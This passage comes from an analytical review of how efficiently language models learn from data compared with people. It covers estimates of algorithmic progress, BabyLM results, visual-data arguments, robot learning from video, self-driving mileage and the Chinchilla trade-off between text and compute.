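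The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might have reversed the order. The experiment also left out post-training, text written by models and examples written by paid experts, although these are central to Millidge's argument.

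Better data may explain less of the 22,000-fold figure, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on a fixed set of texts. A model trained on textbooks and worked problems can get much better at exams without becoming much better at predicting Wikipedia. In a reply to Millidge's essay, one of Gundlach's co-authors said that the team's loss-based measure can't capture many changes that make a model more useful, and that the team had not claimed that data makes up whatever their total leaves unexplained. Better data could therefore have produced a large gain on benchmarks while Transformers produced a large reduction in loss.

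### How much did the learning algorithm itself improve?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates improvements to the core learning algorithm from everything else that people call algorithmic progress. He accepts that the Transformer was very important, along with the correct way to scale it. Beyond that, he thinks changes to the core algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, puts the other improvements into four groups:

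- techniques that let models work with long texts, which are probably very important but hard to express as a saving in compute
- engineering that makes better use of particular chips, which can't go on forever because no chip can do more than 100% of its rated work
- better data, including distillation
- new kinds of training and use, such as reinforcement learning, reasoning and image input, which let models do new things

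Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose most of them to fit that total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

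One reader pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes's main source, tested only a handful of inventions, while DeepSeek and the Chinese developer of the Kimi models have described more than a dozen others. Muon, a newer method of adjusting parameters, may be worth a factor of two by itself. Byrnes had already made some allowance for untested techniques, and he raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10 after comments on an earlier version. Another reader objected that experiments on tiny models could easily miss gains that appear only in large ones. Byrnes had conceded that the Gundlach accounting probably contains inaccuracies, but this problem could make his figure several times too low. Gundlach's team added that they had deliberately stopped at 2023, so their paper does not cover reinforcement learning or the newest techniques.

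A reply about chip efficiency supported him. Large training runs used 30% of a chip's rated speed in 2019 and mostly around 40–55% in later years, so efficiency gains can't have saved much more than a factor of two. Most of the effort goes into keeping efficiency from falling as developers connect more chips. Byrnes thinks this work explains part of the fourfold yearly gain that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed at in 2025. If new chips lower efficiency from 60% to 40% and engineers restore it, a company might record a 1.5-fold software improvement. But anyone who has already counted the new chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice.

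The objection to Byrnes's categories is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning saves compute by letting a small model match a larger one trained without it. It also produces its own training examples, and a better algorithm produces better ones, so the choice between crediting the algorithm and crediting the data is arbitrary. Byrnes's figure is best read as a rough estimate for one narrow kind of improvement, and overall progress could still be much faster.

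### Why the shares depend on the starting point

Even perfect measurements wouldn't give a single answer to how much progress came from algorithms. Ho and colleagues' own results for GPT-3 show how much depends on the older model chosen for comparison:

| Starting point | Share from larger models and datasets | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| A recurrent network of 2012 | 81% | 19% |
| An LSTM of 2016 | 89% | 11% |
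| A Transformer of 2018 | 93% | 7% |

Some of this is unsurprising, since a later starting point leaves less time for new inventions. But when the value of an invention depends on compute, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year and never changes the method. Compared with an LSTM, the models become 63% more efficient every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they stay twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. Both rates are correct, so a study that uses an old method as its reference can report rapid progress in algorithms during years when nobody invented a new one.

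The estimated gain from better algorithms also depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms gave about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given. At 2023 compute budgets, they estimate a gain in the thousands. A university group and a large company could therefore honestly report very different gains from algorithms, because they work with different amounts of compute.

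Most studies assume that capability equals algorithms times compute, so a better algorithm multiplies capability by the same factor at any scale. They credit algorithms with whatever compute doesn't explain. Mertens and colleagues' equation likewise gives every model the same efficiency gain in each period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If compute stops growing, capability stays at T² after that point. The paper doesn't claim that AI progress works this way, but it would be hard to rule out something in between using data from a period when both A and T were growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test whether the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, because too few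 of its comparisons began with models of very different sizes.

The Transformer and large amounts of compute make each other more valuable, as tree search and faster machines did in computer Go. It may therefore be wrong to credit separate shares of the progress to algorithms and compute.

### Saving compute by using more data

None of these figures directly measures sample efficiency, and some of the improvements behind them made it worse. The clearest case is the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 45 billion parameters could match Gopher's loss:

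| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Smaller model with the same loss | 45 billion | 920 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

The smaller model has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, but it needs three times as much text. This is a normal result for the method. Ho and colleagues put Chinchilla's gain at 2 to 4 for the leading models of the time, which Epoch AI, in its summary of their paper, counts as 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. This progress saved compute, but the models learned less from each example.

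When a new method saves both compute and data, the saving in data is usually smaller. If a method reduces parameters and tokens by the same factor, a 100-fold saving in compute corresponds to only a tenfold saving in data, and a 22,000-fold saving in compute corresponds to a saving of about 150-fold in data.

Splitting Hernandez and Brown's figures into passes over the data and compute per pass comes closer to measuring sample efficiency. Of the 44-fold gain in image recognition, a factor of 22 came from fewer passes over the images and a factor of 2 from less compute per pass. An earlier network, GoogLeNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but over twice as much compute per pass, so its total gain was 4.3-fold. The later networks learned more each time they saw an image. But they all trained on the same collection, so the result doesn't show that they could have learned as well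 from fewer different images.

In reinforcement learning, researchers count the examples a program needs to learn a task. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner of programs that learned video games and simulated physical tasks. The practice needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. So sample efficiency can improve quickly, at least where researchers set out to improve it.

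For language models, Ho and colleagues' formula has a separate term for how much each token contributes. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, this term accounts for 17% of the improvement, while better use of parameters accounts for 2%. Anson Ho considers this very weak evidence that algorithms were learning more from the same text, because the margins of error are wide and small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the result. The term also rises when developers train on better text, and the formula can't separate that effect from better algorithms.

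## How much less data do people need than language models?

Language models may have become better at learning from each token, but they still train on far more text than people read. Common estimates of the gap range from ten thousand-fold to a million-fold, mostly because they are based on counts of different things.

### Counting the words

A common estimate is that a child has heard about 100 million words by age 12, which may be a little high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a study by Gilkerson and colleagues that gives a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon give a faster rate in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), about 50 million words by age five. Dwarkesh Patel assumes in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people hear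 or read 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that is 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by age 18, which fits his figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood.

The highest of these yearly rates is almost six times the lowest. It is also unclear whether overheard speech should count. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. But they also cite evidence that children learning English get little from speech they overhear.

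The figures for models vary even more. Patel estimates that today's leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but he gives no source. The table shows how many tokens a model was trained on for each word a person has encountered.

| Words a person has met | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) | Llama 3 (15 trillion) | A model trained on 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million (low estimate, age 12) | 58,000 | 625,000 | 4.2 million |
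| 100 million (common estimate, age 12) | 14,000 | 150,000 | 1 million |
| 200 million (Patel, adulthood) | 7,000 | 75,000 | 500,000 |

Patel describes the gap as close to a million-fold, which would require a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. All these ratios are slightly too high, because one word can be split into several tokens.

Comparing a model's training data with the text a person encounters doesn't show how much text the model needs to match that person. Developers use extra text to keep models small, and the data covers medicine, law, programming and many languages, which no one person learns in full. A fairer test gives a model as much text as a child encounters and measures how much it learns.

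### BabyLM: training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in a yearly competition called BabyLM, in which they train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers supply text that is 58% conversation and film subtitles, with children's books and simple Wikipedia articles making up the rest. Entrants can use their own text instead.

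Since 2025, the BabyLM Challenge has also limited the total text a model can train on, including repeats, to ten passes over a full-sized dataset. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that extra passes had improved results in 2024, which favoured teams with more compute. They also thought it implausible that children learn from dozens or hundreds of repetitions.

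The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, tracking objects as they move between boxes, and language understanding after further training. Two tests compare models with people directly. One checks whether people read more slowly at words to which the model gave a low probability, and the other checks whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

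The most successful methods have changed the network or the training task:

- The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, let each layer of the network use a combination of the outputs of all the earlier layers. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners that year beat Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on far more text, on the competition's tests.
- The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words.
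- In 2025 a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many words hidden, won the Strict track on language tasks. The Strict-Small winner concentrated on hiding the words it found hardest to predict.

Many entrants have also tried ordering the text from easy to hard, as if teaching a child, but this hasn't consistently helped. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and overall score in the two text-only tracks, although the entries also differed in many other ways.

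Progress since 2024 has been slow. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 rules for comparison, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the Strict language tasks, while the 2025 winner averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT scored 57.3.

The table below compares grammar scores. Bazin and colleagues collected the earlier results and the human ones. The 2026 figures are leaderboard scores. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports those for May, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues report those for September in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

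| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million | 86% |
| Ten leading Strict-Small entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 67–73% |
| Best Strict entry, May 2026 | 100 million | 80.75% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults' combined judgments | | 96% |

The 2026 scores are probably lower partly because repeated reading is limited, and partly because entrants compete on an average of nine tests. It is often hard to tell what produced a good result. For example, the models in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which came sixth and seventh of 55 in the Strict track, differed from the GPT-2 baseline in network design, size, training task and method of adjusting parameters.

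### How far the best systems are from people

On BLiMP, a test of grammar, GPT-BERT came within a few points of an individual adult. Charpentier and colleagues also found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For this kind of grammar, a model can come close to an adult's score after training on about as many words as a child hears, and vastly more text adds little.

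Models do much worse on rarer constructions that children still master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children failed to learn the right rule. On PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions, a model with GPT-2's design scored 65% after training on 10 million words. On forming questions, the same design barely beat guessing even with 50 million words, about what a five-year-old has heard. Children's grammar is adult-like by that age, so more text of the same sort wouldn't obviously fix this. But GPT-2 is an old design that also does poorly on BLiMP, and a design like GPT-BERT's might do better.

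The gap is also wide outside grammar. In 2025 the best entries still scored below people on language understanding, and a separate study found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. On the Strict-Small leaderboard of September 2026, the ten leading entries listed by Yang and colleagues scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on judging everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that, according to its developers, did the research autonomously. Its second model raised the overall score only from 42.02 to 42.25.

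Language models provide little evidence that children need fewer words because adults speak to them simply. Two models with GPT-2's design got the same BLiMP score after one was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children and the other on the same amount of text from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models probably learn in different ways. Alternatively, simple speech may help children mainly because it comes with gestures and visible objects, which transcripts leave out.

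### Has evolution already done the training?

Some people reply that evolution did the equivalent of a model's main training, and that what a child hears is only the final adjustment.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain a trained model. His figure of 3 gigabytes is an overestimate. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each takes 2 bits because it is one of four possibilities, so the total is 0.75 gigabytes. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, as Patel assumes, the whole genome provides less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one.

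A simpler argument applies to language. A baby can learn whichever language it grows up with, so it can't have inherited the vocabulary of English or the peculiarities of English grammar.

Evolution could still have supplied something small but very useful. Patel thinks it found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which measure how well a learner is doing. He says Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, considers the loss functions more important. In people these might include pain, curiosity and the pleasure of company. Evolution also fixed the brain's general layout. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children are born with constraints on which grammars they will consider, so they would need no examples to rule out moving the first "is".

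BabyLM is a partial test of Chomsky's idea, since its models have no built-in grammar. Bazin and colleagues disagree with researchers who have claimed that language models refute him, because the BabyLM models still fail on the constructions that matter most to his argument. These failures don't prove him right, though, since a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

The genome's size limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much experience went into finding that information. Similarly, the code for a Transformer fits in a few hundred lines but took researchers decades to develop. Evolution may have taken an enormous number of lifetimes to find a short set of instructions for building a good learner. If those lifetimes count as training data, people are much less sample-efficient than they appear from the word counts.

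The human advantage may come from evolution, but that makes little practical difference to a developer who is short of data. If children learn from fewer words because they inherit better learning rules, then a better way of learning exists and machines don't have it. An evolutionary origin would suggest, though, that the advantage could be hard to reproduce.

### An experienced person against a blank network

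Another objection is that many comparisons set an experienced adult against a network that starts with random parameters. This objection is strong for skills that people learn late, such as driving. It is weaker for the word counts, because they start at birth, when a child knows no words either.

For later skills, it would be fairer to compare an educated adult with a model that has finished its main training. Patel argues that the adult would still need far less data. He says that for each skill they add, developers need at least hundreds of experts to write example answers, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

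Patel's evidence comes mainly from the industry that supplies these examples. He points to job advertisements from two companies, Mercor and Surge, for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal reports on company mergers. He also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, but they can't copy its developer's training tricks that way, so Patel infers that data must be driving most of the progress. The inference is weak, because techniques also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

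The demand for expert examples also doesn't show how many a model needs to match a competent person. A company selling a model wants it to handle every variation of a task for millions of users, which is more than an employer asks of a trainee. The company may need examples from hundreds of experts to cover those variations, even if the model could learn an ordinary version of the task from far fewer examples.

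Some evidence also goes against Patel. In the mathematics experiment in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, about 1,000 worked solutions were enough for a trained model to get more than a quarter of the hard questions right, and a keen student might work through that many too. Trained models can also learn simple tasks from a few examples in the input. They may need many examples only when they can't reuse what they already know.

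A direct test would teach an educated person and a trained model a skill new to both, then count the examples each needed to reach the same level. Patel reports no such test, and it would be difficult to run because a model trained on trillions of tokens may already have seen the skill. His claim is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is indirect.

### What remains of the gap

These objections don't explain the whole gap. By about age five, children have adult-like grammar after hearing perhaps 50 million words. A model trained on the same number of words, usually with several passes over them, can still fail at forming questions. Neither the breadth of a leading model's training text nor an adult's experience can explain this difference. No single ratio describes the gap, because it is small for simple grammar and much larger for unusual constructions, everyday knowledge and conversation.

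The exact size of the gap also depends on whether repeats count. A Strict model that makes ten passes over 100 million words reads a billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. The early BabyLM rules allowed any number of passes on the grounds that people can go back to their memories and keep learning from them. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no justification for this. If remembering a sentence works like hearing it again, the word count also understates how much practice a child gets.

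Inherited learning rules pose a similar problem, and so does everything a child sees and touches while learning to speak. Adding pictures hasn't helped small models so far. In *Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), adding pictures lowered BLiMP scores by about 3.8 points, apparently in large part because captions replaced half of the ordinary text.

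## Does perception explain why people learn from less?

Children hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but they also spend years looking at things, handling them and moving about. Some researchers think this experience explains why children need fewer words. A child who has watched dogs only has to attach the word "dog" to something familiar, whereas a model trained on text has to learn what dogs are from what people write about them.

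### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, which now work so well that people don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people find it hard because they are still bad at it. If so, the skills people find easiest should be the hardest to build into a machine.

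The pattern still partly holds. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a 2026 talk in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that there are no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. But machines now recognise faces and voices well, which are also old skills. One possible reason for the difference is that the web holds vast numbers of photographs and recordings, but very few records of what hands feel and do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox only describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which will be hard.

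The paradox is also only about how difficult it is to build skills. Even if Moravec was right, perception might not help people learn language or reasoning from few examples. LeCun's argument about data is meant to show that it does.

### How much does a four-year-old see?

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and left to found AMI, a company that builds world models, which are learned simulators that predict what follows from an action. He set out his calculation in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

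- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds.
- The optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's brain.
- A language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.

The child has therefore taken in about 58 times as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that text contains too little information to replace that experience.

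The 20 megabytes a second is the weakest figure. In a written version of LeCun's argument, reproduced in Le's *Model Distillation* (2025), it is calculated from two eyes with a million nerve fibres each and 10 bytes a second per fibre. But Koch and colleagues, who measured guinea-pig retinas in 2006, estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through its roughly one million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The last column below uses this lower rate and assumes that the second eye adds 20%, because the two eyes see mostly the same scene.

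| | LeCun, 2024 | With the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data from both eyes | 20 MB a second | 1.5 MB a second |
| Total by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 8.6 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Compared with 10 trillion tokens | 58 times | 4 times |
| Compared with Llama 3 (15 trillion) | 38 times | 3 times |
| Compared with Qwen3 (36 trillion) | 16 times | 1.2 times |

LeCun's own figures have changed in the same direction. According to The Next Web, he said in the 2026 talk that a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet each amount to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

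Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method, an hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling counts the same as an hour in a busy kitchen. Lex Fridman, who interviewed LeCun, objected that language is already highly compressed. The sentence "Glass breaks when you drop it" takes about 30 bytes, while one second of watching a glass fall takes 20 million by LeCun's count.

LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but in the version that Le reproduces, he says that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. This kind of learning trains a system to predict one part of its data from another, so it only works if the parts are related. A picture of random static has as many bytes as any other picture of the same size, but it contains nothing to learn. He is right, but this is also a reason not to compare learners by how many bytes they receive.

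Whether people have far more data than a language model or far less depends on the unit. *The data black hole at the center of AI* converts a person's sensory experience into tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, about a thousandth of its estimate for a leading model's training data. A total of 100 billion would be about 260 tokens for each waking second, or roughly one small image a second for a model that divides images into 256 patches.

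### People who grow up without sight or hearing

People born blind are not at a great disadvantage in learning to speak and reason, although by LeCun's arithmetic they miss nearly all of the data that sighted people take in. This is evidence that the amount of visual data isn't what makes people efficient learners. *The data black hole at the center of AI* adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. This point is weaker, because the essay gives no figure for how many words they take in, and a child whose parents sign may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

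The evidence from blind people shows that learning to talk and think doesn't require a huge stream of images, but not that perception is unnecessary. A blind child can still touch and hear things, move around, choose what to explore and find out at once what happens. Touch may supply few bytes but much of the useful information. Deafblind people are a harder test, though they can still touch and move. Helen Keller, the best-known case, is not a pure one because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

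LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some kind of reality, even a simulated one. Touch would presumably provide that grounding, so the evidence from blindness is a strong objection to his byte count but a much weaker one to his belief in grounding.

Other children hear very little language. Frank (2023) estimates that some have heard only about 6 million words by age five, and notes that such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Language models trained on human-like amounts of text could not do this. Something other than words must explain the child's ability, but it could be inherited learning rules just as easily as perception.

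### Seeing and knowing what you see

Perception could help a learner in two ways. It supplies information about the present scene, and over the years it builds up expectations about what things are and how they behave. The video-game experiment by Dubey and colleagues suggests that the expectations matter a great deal. Besides hiding all the visual clues about objects at once, the researchers hid them separately, with new players for each version:

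| Version of the game | Average time |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder has a different texture | 7.6 minutes |
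| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All the clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

Players could see the screen equally well in every version, but what they saw was less useful in the altered ones. In the original game, nearly all went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 reached the key first. With all the clues hidden, they wandered almost at random, and many said they could only finish by memorising the game. The 20 minutes may be an underestimate, because many players gave up before the end, and the researchers had to more than double the pay to encourage people to finish.

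Very general expectations mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. People must have learned about keys and doors, since nobody inherits that knowledge, but the experiment can't show whether an interest in objects that stand out is learned or innate. Either way, a machine would have to get these expectations from experience or from a programmer, not from a sharper camera.

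### Robots that learn from video

Video is an easy way to give a machine some of that experience. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict an abstract description of the missing parts rather than their pixels. LeCun, a co-author, favours this approach because a system can predict the path of a thrown ball but not the position of every leaf behind it, and having to predict pixels would make it waste computation on the leaves.

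The researchers then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how each movement would change the scene. The robot uses it to plan:

1. It gets a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate.
2. It predicts the results of 800 possible movements and finds those that bring the scene closest to the picture.
3. It repeats the search ten times, each time trying movements near the best ones so far.
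4. It makes the best movement, looks again and starts over.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed any training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million recorded robot attempts, and V-JEPA 2 on about 23,000.

| Task (ten attempts in each laboratory) | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
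|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple and people helped. For picking and placing, the robot also got pictures of two intermediate stages, so it didn't have to work out the sequence itself. That may be why it did better on this task than on grasping alone. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

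The amount of video doesn't seem to be the main limitation. A million hours is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child is still far better at handling objects. Increasing the collection from 2 million clips to 22 million raised average accuracy on recognition tests by only one percentage point. Cosmos, a rival system that generates full video images, was trained on 20 million hours and never picked up and placed an object in the same kind of test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cosmos was so slow that it could evaluate only 80 movements at a time, but it suggests that how a system learns from video matters at least as much as the amount.

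Later work has applied video training to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), a real robot given V-JEPA 2's descriptions of the scene put a bowl on a plate more reliably than the standard version, with a fifth as many demonstrations. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) trained a robot model partly on videos of people. When the robot failed to grasp something, it opened its gripper and tried again, although none of its robot demonstrations showed this. Two other models didn't retry. But the VLA-JEPA robot picked up a banana only about half the time, no better than the stronger of those two models, and it never completed a similar task with peaches.

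### Why do self-driving cars need so many miles?

A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system on. The table is based on assumptions of an average speed of 30 miles an hour and 93,000 waking hours by age 16.

| | Hours on the road | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with a 16-year-old's waking life |
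|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times even after counting the teenager's whole life. Tesla's mileage falls within that range and Waymo's doesn't, although Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles.

All these ratios probably exaggerate the difference in learning ability. The fleets keep driving whether or not the developers learn anything from it, so the miles driven can exceed the miles needed for learning. A company also needs many miles just to check how its cars handle rare dangers. And Waymo has to meet a higher standard than a new driver, who is allowed to be mediocre, because its cars run with nobody at the wheel.

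Machines' lack of prior experience explains much of the remaining gap. The teenager already understands roads, pedestrians and moving objects, and counting that experience reduces Waymo's ratio from 330,000 to 70. If prior experience explained the whole gap, a developer could train a general-purpose system on years of video and simulated movement, then teach it to drive in 20 hours. No one has publicly shown that this works. The robot experiments suggest that video helps, but needing five times fewer demonstrations is a small improvement compared with these gaps.

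The onboard computer may also be too small. Larger models generally need less data, but a car has to run its model on its own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at half a byte each if it held nothing else. A brain has at least 3,000 times as many connections, though a connection and a parameter may not be equivalent. However, this limit applies only to the model that runs in the car. A developer could train a much larger model in a data centre and distil it into a small one. If large models could learn to drive from a few hundred hours, this would be an attractive way to save data. No one has demonstrated it, but that isn't decisive, because companies that already have billions of miles of driving data have little reason to try.

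A worse learning method therefore remains a serious possibility. Waymo and Tesla both already train their systems in learned simulators, so the problem can't simply be that the cars have no way to practise in imagination. Most likely, all three causes contribute and prior experience accounts for much of the raw ratio. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the rest comes from method and how much from size.

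### Do pictures and video reduce the text a model needs?

A model can learn the names of things from little data. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. They trained two networks together, one for images and one for words, to produce similar representations of each remark and the scene in which someone said it. In tests that required choosing which of four pictures matched a word, the model did well on 22 common categories from the child's surroundings and modestly on 64 categories in unfamiliar pictures.

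Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with 500 hours of video from three children, aged 6 to 32 months. They trained separate models on each child's recordings, and all learned to match words with objects. The models could also recognise objects in another child's video and, to some degree, in ordinary photographs. Changing the network made only a modest difference.

So a general-purpose network can learn some nouns from a small part of a child's experience. But it had an easier task than the child because it received speech already transcribed into words. In the later study, the transcripts came from Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on far more speech than any child hears. Neither experiment tested whether the pictures reduced the number of words needed to learn grammar or reasoning.

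Testing this would take two models trained on the same text, one of them with added pictures or video. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin and gives little sign that such additions reduce the amount of text a model needs. The lower grammar scores that Hotta and colleagues found may come from the loss of ordinary text rather than from the pictures. Grammar may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a picture of a barking dog doesn't show where to put the verb in a question. Research on children doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of how physical experience shapes language learning, researchers have either not found or not studied the relevant effects in younger children.

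Video does help models answer questions about video. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 8 billion parameters and got the best results for that size on several tests of physical understanding. The video network had learned without any text, which shows that a system can learn a good deal about the visual world before language is added. But the language model had already had its usual training on text, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned from less text. Reasoning puzzles don't provide clearer evidence. Researchers have had some success treating the grid puzzles of the ARC test as images, but that changes how a model reads the puzzle and adds no experience of the world.

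## Can more computing power make up for limited data?

Training on pictures and video has so far done little to reduce the amount of text a language model needs. A developer short of text can also use more compute to train on the text it already has. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in main training runs grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year. Over five years at those rates, compute would grow about 1,000-fold and web text by 16%. Compute-optimal training with that much more compute would need about 32 times as much text.

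Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, in work that papers published in 2026 still cite, that developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year, so a stock ten times larger would delay that date by less than two years. Good text runs short sooner. Lovelace and colleagues point out that raw text is abundant, but developers now discard much of it, and there is far less text in specialised fields such as mathematics or in less common languages.

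### How much text a bigger model can save

In the Chinchilla formula, where the reducible loss is A/N^α + B/D^β, a larger model can compensate for missing text only until the first term reaches zero. The maximum saving takes three steps to derive:

1. In a compute-optimal model, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The reducible loss is therefore (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
2. With infinitely many parameters, A/N^α disappears. If D′ is the new number of tokens, the reducible loss is B/D′^β.
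3. For the two losses to be equal, D/D′ must be (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. With the corrected constants, most of the saving comes from the first increases in size:

| Parameters | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times as many | 5.3 times less | 19 times as much |
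| 1,000 times as many | 6.3 times less | 160 times as much |
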